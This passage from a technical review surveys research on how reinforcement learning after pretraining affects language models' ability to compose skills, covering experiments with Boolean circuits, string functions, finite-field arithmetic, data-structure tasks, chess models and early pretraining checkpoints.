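The grammar makes it possible to check this without sampling. A program could list the valid macros for a given word and calculate the probability the base model assigns to each. If those probabilities were around 1%, RL would mostly have amplified individual shortcuts and then combined them. If they were closer to one in a billion, the case that RL constructed the macros themselves would be much stronger.

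### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

Abdulsalam and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a public model about a hundred times larger than their own, to test whether RL can teach merging as a general operation. The task was to simplify circuits of logic gates, one gate at a time. The "exclusive or" operation, written ⊕, is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. For example, a circuit with g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁ simplifies in two steps, first to g₁ = 0 (always false) and then to g₂ = A. A macro does both steps at once by simplifying A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

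Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included Boolean algebra. The researchers therefore replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens, then used SFT to teach the model what each token did, the format, and how to remove single gates. The SFT examples contained none of the macros tested later. Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings.

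GRPO followed, with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens. As in the grammar, the limit made the ordinary solution too long at all but the easiest level. There were 40 test circuits at each level. With 1,024 samples, the SFT model solved 39 of the easiest ones but rarely solved any of the others. With only 16 samples, the GRPO model solved the following numbers of harder circuits:

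| Lines that the model had to save | Circuits solved after GRPO |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 of 40 |
| 2 | 20 of 40 |
| 3 | 6 of 40 |
| 4 | 4 of 40 |

All 57 of these solutions used at least one valid macro. A program checked all the steps using exact Boolean algebra and found no solution that reached the right answer through an invalid step. The sharp fall in the last two rows suggests that the model could merge a few steps but had trouble doing so repeatedly.

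The checks also show which kinds of macro the model learned. In the table below, X and Y stand for any expression, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Macro | Required by the RL problems | Correct uses after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model scored perfectly on the first two macros with different variables each time, which is good evidence that it learned operations rather than fixed strings. The third macro shows some transfer, but nine circuits are too few to measure it well, since seven out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The third macro also closely resembles the other two, because in all three the model can drop a part of the expression that is always true or always false.

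The fourth macro works differently, and the model never used it. It is absorption, a standard law of Boolean algebra that a model like Qwen has very probably seen in ordinary notation. The failure suggests that the model wasn't simply translating the unfamiliar tokens back into rules it had already learned, and that RL taught it one family of shortcuts rather than a general ability to merge any valid steps.

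Ma and Anand (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about RL in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They trained several public models, including Qwen3-4B, to write programs by combining simple operations. The ability to compose came from SFT, specifically from a handful of examples that had no shortcut. Ten times as much data with shortcuts had no effect. RL preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

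The two findings may be compatible, because the experiments measured different things. Ma and Anand tested whether RL lets a model combine more operations than before. In the circuit task, SFT had already taught the model to remove gates, and RL taught it to do so in fewer lines.

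## Invented skills taught to models whose pretraining is unknown

In their circuit experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues could rename the logic gates but could not find out what Qwen had already learned about simplifying circuits. Several other studies make the same compromise by teaching a public model operations under invented names and then applying RL. Two of them reach conflicting conclusions about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has practised only separately.

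### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 string functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta. One function removes vowels, another doubles every character, and a third reverses the string. The functions are familiar programming exercises, but they have meaningless names such as func_16.

To teach the single functions, the researchers gave Llama a function's Python definition and an input string and asked it to work out the result. They collected ten answers to each of 50,000 problems, dropped the problems that Llama always solved, and kept the correct answers to the rest. They deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 116,000 remaining examples. From then on, the prompts included only the functions' names, so the model had to recall what each function did.

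In the second stage, the model trained on single functions, on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), or on an equal mixture of the two. RL used an outcome reward, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The model had learned all 25 functions in the first stage, but RL used only some of them. The test problems combined the others, so a model could not succeed by memorising pairs.

One test problem asks for func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function acts first:

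```
func_2 removes vowels:         htoek  → htk
func_14 doubles each letter:   htk    → hhttkk
func_10 alternates the case:   hhttkk → hHtTkK
```

Before the second stage, the model applied one function to the original string, confused that function with another, and stopped at "hToEk". After RL on single functions, it removed the vowels and alternated the case but left out the doubling, which gave "hTk". After RL on pairs, it first doubled the letters of the original string, then went back, doubled the output of func_2 instead, and reached the right answer.

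### Practising single functions or pairs

RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90% but improved accuracy on combinations only a little. RL on pairs improved accuracy on pairs of functions not used in that training and on more deeply nested combinations. Repeated rounds of RFT on the same pairs, with fresh samples from the latest model each time, did much worse than RL.

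| Second stage of training | Accuracy, two functions | Accuracy, three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

With four nested functions, RL that included pairs raised accuracy from about 1% to 15%. With five, the model trained on the mixture of single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 points with one sample and by about 25 with 1,024. By the pass@k test, this widening gap looks like more than amplification, although the starting model could already solve some of the deeper problems, with about 5% accuracy on three functions.

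Yuan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the answers to three-function problems. In the starting model, the RFT model and the model trained by RL on single functions, ignoring the composition accounted for more than 50% and misreading its structure for more than 35%. RL on pairs of functions eliminated the errors of ignoring the composition, and the most common failure became a mistake in carrying out an individual function, at 55%.

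These results answer an objection based on *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests on which RL greatly improved isolated skills but almost never taught models to combine them. Yuan and colleagues point out that training on isolated skills doesn't reward a model for combining them. Their own model also failed to combine functions when trained only on single ones, but it succeeded when the training problems included pairs.

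It is less certain how new the combining skill was. Llama's pretraining data very probably included a lot of code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained the model on 116,000 examples that each contained exactly one function, which may have taught it to look for one function and stop. Such a habit would explain the error of ignoring the composition, so RL on pairs may have partly undone damage from the first stage. A simple check would be to give the original Llama model the function definitions and measure how often it evaluates nested calls correctly.

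A model can also get some problems right without composing, because some of the functions often leave their input unchanged. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, which most short strings don't have, and another removes everything except letters. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the task, dropped functions that leave most inputs unchanged, and kept only problems in which every function affects the result.

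These lucky successes might partly explain why RFT did so badly, since RFT does not train the model on the answers in which the same shortcut fails. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require counting how many of the answers RFT kept had skipped a function.

### Transfer from strings to Countdown

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether practice at combining string functions would help with the Countdown number game. They fine-tuned a model on both the string functions and basic Countdown skills, then applied RL only to string tasks. They measured average accuracy over 32 samples on Countdown puzzles with three numbers.

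| Training before RL | RL on strings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| String functions and Countdown | None | about 17% |
| String functions and Countdown | Single functions | about 20% |
| String functions and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | 35% |

A model given the same RL on pairs but no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely. On puzzles with four numbers, the best model solved only about 6%, and the others solved almost none. Yuan and colleagues conclude that skill at composition can transfer to a new task, but only when the model already has that task's basic skills.

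The run with RL on single functions is a good control because it shows that extra RL on strings does not by itself produce most of the gain. But a nested string expression specifies which operation comes next, while in Countdown the model has to search for it. Practice on pairs of functions may have taught the model to write longer answers and continue after an intermediate result, which would also let it try more combinations of numbers in Countdown. Comparing models at equal answer length would help separate this effect from a more specific skill of composition.

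### Arithmetic with relabelled numbers

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and made arithmetic unfamiliar. The task uses the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so 7 + 8 gives 4 (a system called a finite field). Each problem randomly assigns the symbols e0 to e10 to the 11 numbers, and the prompt lists which symbol stands for which number.

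Problems come in two types. An evaluation problem gives a starting value and asks for the result of several additions and multiplications. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting value. Suppose e8 means 3, e4 means 1 and e7 means 10. If adding e8 and then e4 to an unknown number gives e8, the shortest method is to work backwards: 3 − 1 = 2, and 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 in this system, so the answer is e7. A forward solution instead calls the unknown x, adds both numbers to get x + 4 = 3, and solves for x.

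The forward and backward methods can each solve both types of problem, but each is awkward on the type it doesn't suit. To evaluate an expression backwards, the model has to write the answer as an unknown, undo every operation on it, and set the result equal to the known starting value. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 2,048 worked problems with two to five steps, using only forward solutions, only backward solutions, or a random mixture that ignored the problem type. All three models solved about 80% of new problems of the same length.

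The models were then trained with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps, split equally between the two types. On problems of this length, the model taught only forward reasoning levelled off at about 60%, the one taught only backward reasoning levelled off at about 50%, and the one taught both reached at least 95%.

| Methods taught | Stage | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|---|
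| Forward | Before RL | 97.1% | 10.7% |
| Forward | After RL | 99.3% | 11.0% |
| Backward | Before RL | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| Backward | After RL | 11.6% | 96.0% |
| Both | Before RL | 64.3% | 27.1% |
| Both | After RL | 97.1% | 94.1% |

Each plateau averages near-perfect accuracy on one type of problem and near-chance accuracy on the other. With 11 possible answers, a random guess is right 9% of the time, so the unsuitable method was hardly better than guessing on long problems. Neither single-method model discovered the other method during RL.

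### Choosing a method by problem type

Reweighting can account for most of the mixed model's improvement if it happens separately for each type of problem. If the model starts by using each method half the time and is as accurate with each as the corresponding single-method model, one round of the refitting rule would raise forward reasoning to 97.1/(97.1 + 11.9), or 89%, of its answers on evaluation problems. Backward reasoning would rise to 38.9/(38.9 + 10.7), or 78%, of its answers on inversion problems. After two rounds, these shares would be 99% and 93%.

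This change hardly shows in the overall share of each method when the two types of problem are equally common. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ran RL on mixtures with 75% or 90% evaluation problems. In both runs, the share of forward answers came to match the share of evaluation problems, and accuracy was nearly perfect.

The 90% mixture is the most informative. Based on the forward model's accuracies after RL, a model that used forward reasoning on every problem would score about 90%, so it would have little reward left to gain. But all its answers would use forward reasoning, rather than the observed 90%. A model that used forward reasoning on a random 90% of problems would match that share but score only about 83%, because it would often use the wrong method. The observed share and accuracy are both possible only if the model's choice of method depended on the problem.

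Zhao and colleagues' models mostly converged on a single format, but this is compatible with the finite-field result. In the finite-field task, neither method is good on both types of problem, so a model earns more reward by using both. In the mathematics experiments, one format may have been the most accurate on nearly all questions. The finite-field prompts also make the two types easy to tell apart, since an inversion problem mentions an unknown.

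Selecting a method took only about 40 training steps to learn, and accuracy within each method kept improving afterwards. Another run separated the two effects by applying RL only to problems with two to five steps, the length used in fine-tuning. On longer evaluation problems, the mixed model rose to 91.5%, because forward reasoning was already reliable there. On longer inversion problems it reached only 32.2%. Choosing the right method could not help much there, because backward reasoning had started at about 39% on problems of that length. RL on longer problems was needed to make backward reasoning reliable, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that practice works best just beyond what the model has already mastered.

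### A disagreement about composition

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then joined several problems into one. In a two-part problem, the model solves for one unknown, calls the answer y₁, and uses y₁ as a number in the second part. They fine-tuned one model on such problems, with one arithmetic step in each part, and another only on ordinary problems. They then trained both with RL on problems with three to five parts and one or two steps per part.

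RL substantially improved the model that had seen two-part examples but did not improve the other model at all, even though that model had learned the arithmetic needed for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that RL can extend composition to longer chains but cannot teach it from scratch. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues, whose model had seen no worked compositions of the string functions before RL.

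The experiments differ in many ways, including model size, but the length of the composed problems used in RL is especially important. Yuan and colleagues let their string model practise on problems with two parts, while the shortest composed problems in the finite-field study had three. The finite-field model without composed examples therefore had to go from one part straight to at least three.

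The decisive comparison would be to run RL on two-part finite-field problems, starting from the model that had never seen one. If it learned to solve those and then three-part problems, worked examples would not be essential. A second run could start from the string model and leave out problems with fewer than four or five nested functions. If RL then failed, the results of the two studies would agree.

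### How often the starting model succeeds

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, express the importance of early success in a short formula. Take some useful event in an answer, such as carrying a result correctly from one part to the next. Let p be its probability before an update, D the amount by which it raises the chance of success, and R the average success rate. Among rewarded answers, the event is more common than before by

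p(1 − p)D / R.

As with the refitting rule, RL cannot reinforce what the model never produces, but here this limit applies to one step in an answer instead of a whole format.

Shin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer from random weights on 200,000 examples of single string functions and 200,000 chains of two, covering every ordered pair of their 21 functions. During direct RL on chains of five functions, the model never sampled a correct answer, so RL had nothing to reinforce. Accuracy was still 0% after 80 million tokens of training and sampling.

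They then gave the same starting model a short warmup on 512 five-function examples built from its own outputs. A program asked the model to apply one function at a time, put each output into the next question, and joined the steps into a full solution. Only 77% of these solutions were correct, which would correspond to about 95% accuracy on each function. After the warmup, accuracy rose steadily during RL and reached 19.2% within 40 million tokens, including those used for the warmup.

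This experiment counts against a simple version of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' conclusion, because it shows that some experience of composition is not always enough. Shin and colleagues' model had seen worked examples of every possible pair of functions, but RL still failed on problems that combined five. The distance between that experience and the RL problems also matters, and the warmup closed that gap without any solutions from outside the model. Qu similarly found that mastering every operation did not help when models never sampled a complete solution.

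Success must also depend on the right behaviour, which is particularly hard to ensure in the finite-field task. Suppose a model connects the parts properly in 1% of its answers, succeeds in 90% of those, and guesses at random otherwise. About 9.9% of its answers earn a reward, but only about one in eleven of those rewarded answers connected the parts. In a string task where guessing never works, every rewarded answer would have composed the functions. With eight rollouts, a finite-field model that only guesses would also get at least one reward in more than half of its groups, so training would keep updating it on lucky guesses. Learning is still possible because answers that connect the parts are more common among the successes than among the failures, but lucky guesses make the useful signal much weaker in a short run.

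### Experience hidden in pretraining

Both of the disputed experiments used public models, so neither can show that composition was absent before RL. Pretraining text contains nested function calls and many exercises in which a later part uses an earlier answer. The experimenters' fine-tuning might preserve what a model learned from such text in one case and suppress it in another. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on their 2,048 examples for 20 passes, which could easily teach a model to solve one problem and stop.

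A second experiment by Shin and colleagues suggests that what a model learned in its unknown pretraining can help. They fine-tuned a public model, Qwen3.5-2B, on programs that each performed one operation. The composed task was to write code that applied three operations in order. Direct RL worked here, reaching 54.3% accuracy, even though the researchers had supplied no composed examples. With a warmup like the one for strings, the model reached 55.6% using half as many generated tokens.

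Qwen's pretraining data almost certainly included many programs that pass one function's output to another, while the small transformer was trained only on strings and functions. That could explain why one model needed a warmup and the other did not. But the chains also differed in length, three operations against five, and the tasks differed too, since one was writing code and the other was working out a string. A fair test would give a model trained from scratch and a public model the same functions and chain length, and first measure how often each succeeds.

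Abdulsalam and colleagues showed with their rewriting grammar that a model trained from scratch can also learn to merge steps through RL, so prior exposure to human text is not always necessary. However, their pretraining data contained runs of consecutive steps, and RL worked poorly when such runs were rare. None of these studies shows that RL can teach composition to a model known to have seen no examples of consecutive steps.

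### Connecting one skill to the next

The results may also disagree because the two tasks connect their skills differently. Every string function takes a string and returns one, so a model can often pass one result directly to the next function. In the finite-field problems, the model has to translate an answer back into a symbol, name it y₁ and later recognise that name as a number to add or multiply by. A two-part example teaches both this procedure and the general idea of solving one part after another.

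Kong and colleagues call these connections routing mechanisms and treat them as something a model learns in addition to the operations. In controlled experiments based on Yuan and colleagues' string task, they left an operation or a connection out of RL and then tried to repair the gap. Practice on compositions that used the missing item repaired it, while practice on the item in isolation did not. Being able to carry out an operation alone was therefore not enough for a model to use it within a chain.

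In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) separated several kinds of chain using tasks on data structures, which are standard ways for programs to organise information. A single-skill task is, for example, one insertion into a list or a search tree. A composed task is a sequence of operations, each changing the result of the one before. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30.

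| Composed task | After RL on single skills | After RL on composed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated insertions | Marginal gain | Clear gain |
| Insertions and deletions in random order | Little or no gain | Clear gain |
| Separate branches, later combined | Little gain, soon near 0% | Much better, but falls sharply with length |

Success on a chain of operations appears to depend on more than the accuracy of each operation, because single-skill practice helped less than accuracy alone would predict. If errors are independent, raising accuracy on each operation from 95% to 98% would raise success on a chain of ten from 60% to 82%. In the branching task, all the models were already near-perfect on individual operations, yet the model trained on single skills soon failed when it had to combine earlier results.

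He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to accumulating errors and partly to the intermediate states that composed tasks produce, which single-skill practice may not cover. They used the same number of training steps for both kinds of RL, but a composed problem includes several operations instead of one, so some of the advantage of training on composed problems may come from extra practice. Extra practice cannot easily explain the advantage on the branching task, where the individual operations had almost no room to improve.

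Their RL on composed tasks worked without researchers first demonstrating the chains, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Because all the models were public models already trained to follow instructions, this result does not show that RL can supply a connection the model has never seen. It does suggest that the finite-field model may have lacked a way to pass answers between parts rather than the ability to carry out many steps in order, since its ordinary training problems already required up to five consecutive operations.

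Fine-tuning on two-part problems whose second part never uses y₁ would test this directly. These examples would teach the model the layout and how to continue after the first answer, but not how to use that answer in a later part. If RL then improved performance on three-part problems that do need y₁, the model would not have needed a demonstration of how to use an earlier answer.

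## Chess models and early checkpoints: how much pretraining reinforcement learning needs

The public models in these experiments had finished pretraining before RL began, so these experiments cannot show how much pretraining RL needs. To find out, researchers have to save a model at many points during pretraining and run RL on each saved version. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with models that play chess, and Bansal and colleagues did it with a language model trained on web text and mathematics. In both studies, RL usually achieved more when the model had been pretrained for longer. But Bansal and colleagues also got large gains from a model that had seen less than a tenth of its pretraining data.

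### A game written in 81 tokens

The chess models learned from 54 billion tokens of fast games that people played on the website Lichess in 2022. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check or castling. The vocabulary has only 81 tokens, and the list of moves so far determines the position on the board. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens. They removed every game that passed through a position used in the later puzzles.

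SFT then used 33,000 puzzles, each with one correct line of play. For each puzzle, a pretrained 200M model sampled continuations. A program merged them into a tree and wrote it out branch by branch, much like the search traces in Countdown but with no words or arithmetic. Each trace ended with an answer, which was the sampled continuation that a chess engine rated best. Finally, the models trained with GRPO on 62,300 puzzles, with eight rollouts per puzzle and a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

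Chess positions usually have only a few dozen legal moves, so the researchers can calculate the probability the model gives each one. For a pretrained model, they multiply the probabilities of a move's four tokens, then rescale the results so that the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1. After SFT, the choice of move also depends on the reasoning trace, so they sample 128 traces per puzzle and average the move probabilities. They can then see which moves became more or less likely during RL.

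The researchers have every game in the pretraining data, but no catalogue of the tactics in them. They can therefore show that a model rarely chose a correct move before RL, but not that the idea behind the move was missing from its data. Zhao and colleagues' mathematics experiments have the same weakness.

### Predicting the score after RL

The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct next token, measured on games it had not seen. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of 55%, and a loss of 0.5 to 61%. Across the pretraining runs, Shen and colleagues fitted the loss as

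L = 0.412 + A/N^0.401 + B/T^0.679,

where N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and A and B are constants. The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, since human moves are never fully predictable. Doubling the data reduces the last term by about 38%, and doubling the model size reduces the middle one by about 24%.

They then ran RL from 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20M to 680M parameters. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation spent on RL. They describe each run by

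score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20),

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used for RL. The first term is the score at 10^20 operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation. The fitted curve for the first term is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × exp(−12.85 L),

which explains 98% of the variation between runs. A similar but looser curve describes the scores after SFT and before RL. Together, the two curves give the following values.

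| Pretraining loss | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 at 10^20 operations of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.55 | 6.3% | 14.2% |
| 0.50 | 10.3% | 24.2% |

RL multiplies the score by about 2.3 in every row, so a better pretrained model gains more percentage points.

The loss predicts scores after a lot of RL better than it predicts scores before RL. The curve for scores before RL explains only 70% of their variation, and the rank correlation between loss and fitted score grows in magnitude from 0.93 at 10^16 operations of RL to 0.99 at 10^20. The fitting method may explain some of this difference. The runs lasted at most 5,000 steps. For the 20M model, a run of that length would have used only about 6 × 10^18 operations, even if every rollout had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens. Its score at 10^20 is therefore an extrapolation that depends heavily on the slope g, which is itself related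 to pretraining.

The slope correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The best fit also used model size but gave it less weight. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time, ten times as much pretraining data increased the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while a model ten times as large increased it by 0.4 to 1.4. They found this pattern only where scores still had room to rise. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models quickly approached their maximum scores and their slopes became small.

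To test the law, the researchers predicted each run from the other 35. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when they used only the model's size and amount of data, and about 1 point when they also used its measured loss. The error rose to 4.8 points when they predicted the largest models from the three smaller sizes. The law predicts how high a run's scores are better than it predicts how they change. When the loss was estimated from size and data, more than half of the predicted curves fitted worse than a flat line at the run's average. Many of the real curves were almost flat, so small errors could produce this result.

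### Dividing computation between pretraining and RL

With a fixed compute budget, longer pretraining gives RL a better starting model but leaves less computation for RL. For the 20M chess model, the share of computation spent on RL in the best runs rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. The fitted law predicts a similar rise across model sizes, from about 20% at the budget where a 50M model first becomes the best choice to about 28% for a 680M model. Shares close to the optimum give almost the same score, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

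This advice applies to pass@1. RL raised pass@16 in the 20M model but left it almost unchanged or slightly lower in the larger models. Further pretraining could raise pass@16 more than the same amount of computation used for RL.

The quality of the SFT stage may also affect the best division. Shen and colleagues report that their code had not applied a planned adjustment for sequences longer than those in pretraining. Applying it improved SFT results, particularly in the smaller models. Some of RL's gains may therefore have made up for a problem that better SFT would have avoided.

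### Does RL only sharpen the earlier policy?

Amplification is often described as RL making a model more confident in what it already prefers. Shen and colleagues tested a precise version of this idea by asking whether the probabilities after RL are the SFT model's probabilities raised to some power and rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the SFT model plays move A 80% of the time and move B 20%. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives 94% and 6%. Any power above 1 makes the more common move more likely, which is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature. No positive power can put B ahead of A. The power must also be the same in every position, so if 80–20 becomes 94–6 in one position, 60–40 must become 69–31 in another.

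Raising probabilities to a power multiplies the differences between their logarithms by that power. If RL did only this, plotting the log-probabilities after RL against those before it, each measured relative to the average for its position, would give a straight line whose slope is the power. For a 50M model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens, the fitted slope rose from 0.99 after 50 steps of RL to 1.13 after 750, while the share of variation that the line explained fell from 68% to 56%.

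A second method was to find the power that brought the SFT model's probabilities closest to those after RL. After 750 steps, the best single power was 1.35, but it removed only 17% of the measured difference between the two sets of probabilities. When each position had its own power, the median was 1.72 and the middle half of the values ranged from 1.14 to 2.81. RL therefore sharpened the policy on average, but the amount varied widely between positions.

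Noise could account for some of the scatter in the straight-line fit, which counts every legal move equally, including very unlikely ones whose probabilities are hard to estimate from 128 traces. Two separate estimates of the same SFT policy would also differ, and comparing them would show how much scatter noise alone produces.

A poor fit to a power does not rule out reweighting under the KL rule, because the power depends only on how likely a move already was, while the KL rule also depends on the move's reward. If B is the correct move in the example, the KL rule with a penalty of about 0.28 multiplies B's weight relative to A by 36, which raises B's probability from 20% to 90%. This change would fail the power test, even though RL had only reweighted two moves that the model already played.

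### Finding correct moves and reinforcing wrong ones

Shen and colleagues next looked at what happened to the correct move in each position. They distinguished several kinds of change, and these three are the most important.

| Change during RL | Definition |
|---|---|
| Amplification of the correct move | It was already among the model's top three moves, stays there and becomes more likely |
| Discovery in the tail | It had a probability below 5% and was outside the top three, but enters the top three |
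| Amplification of a wrong move | The correct move stays outside the top three, while the wrong move that was the favourite becomes more likely |

On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves that the SFT model already preferred. On harder puzzles, the other two changes became more common. On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the correct one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a large share.

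"Discovery" overstates some of these changes. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. The definition also sets no minimum increase, so a correct move that went from fourth place at 4% to third place at 6% would count. The measure therefore can't show that RL found moves the SFT model was practically unable to play. Because the researchers have the full move probabilities, they could repeat the count with a threshold of one in a thousand or lower, although they would need many more traces to estimate such small probabilities well.

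The wrong moves became more probable even though the reward never favours them. The model had not practised these test puzzles during RL, so updates from other puzzles must have changed the probabilities through the shared weights, as happened to tied tokens in Li and colleagues' small transformers. A general increase in confidence would help on puzzles where the model's most probable move is right and do harm where it is wrong.

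Shen and colleagues use these opposing changes to explain why pass@16 improved so little. On a one-move puzzle, a model that gives the correct move a 4% probability has a 48% chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts. Raising that probability to 50% makes a success almost certain, while lowering it to 1% reduces the chance to 15%. Losses on some hard puzzles can therefore cancel gains on others in pass@16, even while pass@1 rises.

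RL also changed the models' reasoning traces, improving their choice of candidate moves more than their ability to plan far ahead. During RL, the models considered more alternatives, and the engine ranked the moves they considered higher. The correct move appeared in the traces more often, and the models became better at choosing the best move they had considered. But search depth hardly changed, and even after 1,000 steps, few of the 50M model's traces followed the correct line to a depth of four.

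### The same fit in mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1B language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, trained each one briefly while lowering the learning rate, and gave them all the same SFT on worked mathematics solutions. They then ran RL on 24,900 problems from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection.

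The results followed the same pattern as in chess. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This is useful evidence that the relation is not limited to a game with 81 tokens. But the experiment used one model size and one pretraining run, in which loss fell as the number of tokens grew, so it can't separate the effects of loss and token count. Shen and colleagues present the experiment as a qualitative check and do not expect the numbers from chess to apply to language models.

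### Running RL on an unfinished language model

Bansal and colleagues pretrained their 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of which were mathematics. They ran RL alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RL from successive checkpoints, and trained each version until it stopped improving. The questions resembled those in GSM8K.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, and beat SFT alone on pass@1. Part of the early gain may come from learning how to answer, because RL included a small reward for using the required format. The test prompts also differed. The researchers gave the pretraining checkpoints eight worked examples, because those models could not reliably follow instructions, and gave the RL models none.

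The earliest results also depended on chance. In a February 2026 post, Bansal and colleagues say they ran RL with four random seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best result. In an unsuccessful run from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, the training reward rose as it did in a successful one. On new questions, however, the model earned only the reward for correct formatting, and pass@32 fell. Memorised answers could explain this, since the model saw the same questions for up to ten epochs, but the researchers do not establish the cause. The instability disappeared by 10 billion tokens. In the parity experiments, too, RL that began too early could lengthen answers without making them reliably correct.

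Early RL can work without being the best use of compute. Ten passes over about 80,000 questions, with 32 rollouts each, produce 25.6 million answers. If an answer averages 200 tokens, that is about 5 billion tokens, and by Zhang and colleagues' formula an RL token takes 5/3 as much compute as a pretraining token. RL from the earliest checkpoint would then have used about twice as much compute as all the pretraining before it. This rough estimate shows how the result can be compatible with the chess study, where it was better to use most of the compute for pretraining when the total was small.

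Using more rollouts did not make up for a weak starting point. In a separate test on a public 1B model, Bansal and colleagues compared 5 rollouts per question with 64, on questions the model found easy and on ones it found hard. Both rollout counts led to similar final accuracy. The model learned more from each question with 64 rollouts, but it generally reached a given accuracy with less computation when using 5.

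On MATH, RL improved every checkpoint but did not catch up with SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried to close this gap by pretraining two new models. A 4B model trained on the same data started from a higher score but gained no more from RL than the 1B model had. A 1B model trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning gained much more, and RL alone then matched SFT alone. This agrees with the chess result that the amount of pretraining data affects the gain from RL more than model size does. However, the extra data included solutions to MATH-style problems, so RL may have been amplifying solutions that this data had made more common.

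### When SFT comes first

In these GSM8K runs, pass@32 fell during RL only when SFT came first. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from the SFT stage and is not a property of RL itself.

From 10 billion tokens onwards, the finished models reached similar pass@32 whether they were trained with direct RL, SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. Pass@32 rose during direct RL, but when SFT came first, most of that rise happened before RL began. Whether RL appears to add abilities or only sharpen them therefore depends partly on how much an earlier stage has already improved the model. The chess models always had SFT first, which may be one reason pass@16 barely rose in the larger ones.

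The SFT runs above used one worked solution per question. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per question, SFT alone had higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL alone or SFT followed by RL. Many different demonstrations apparently gave the model methods it did not find by sampling. RL after this SFT still gave the best pass@1.

On six general tests outside mathematics, SFT lowered average scores by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried combining the two by averaging an RL update and an SFT update at each training step. Of the methods that used one solution per question, this gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint. It also preserved the general scores, but its pass@1 was lower than that of RL or SFT alone.

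### Introducing worked solutions before the end of pretraining

Worked solutions could also be introduced earlier, during pretraining, rather than in the same stage as RL. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, tested this with a 124M-parameter model trained from random weights on 20 billion tokens of general text and a fixed set of 510 million tokens of reasoning puzzles. A program wrote the puzzle solutions, which demonstrated the basic operations. RL then used puzzles that required new combinations of those operations.

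In the staged version, the model trained on general text, then on the worked solutions, then with RL. Zhang and colleagues' word-problem models, which benefited from mid-training, followed the same order. In the mixed version, Song and colleagues blended the solutions into the last part of pretraining and, in most runs, also included some during RL. Repeating the solutions about four times brought the largest blend in pretraining to 2.14 billion tokens.

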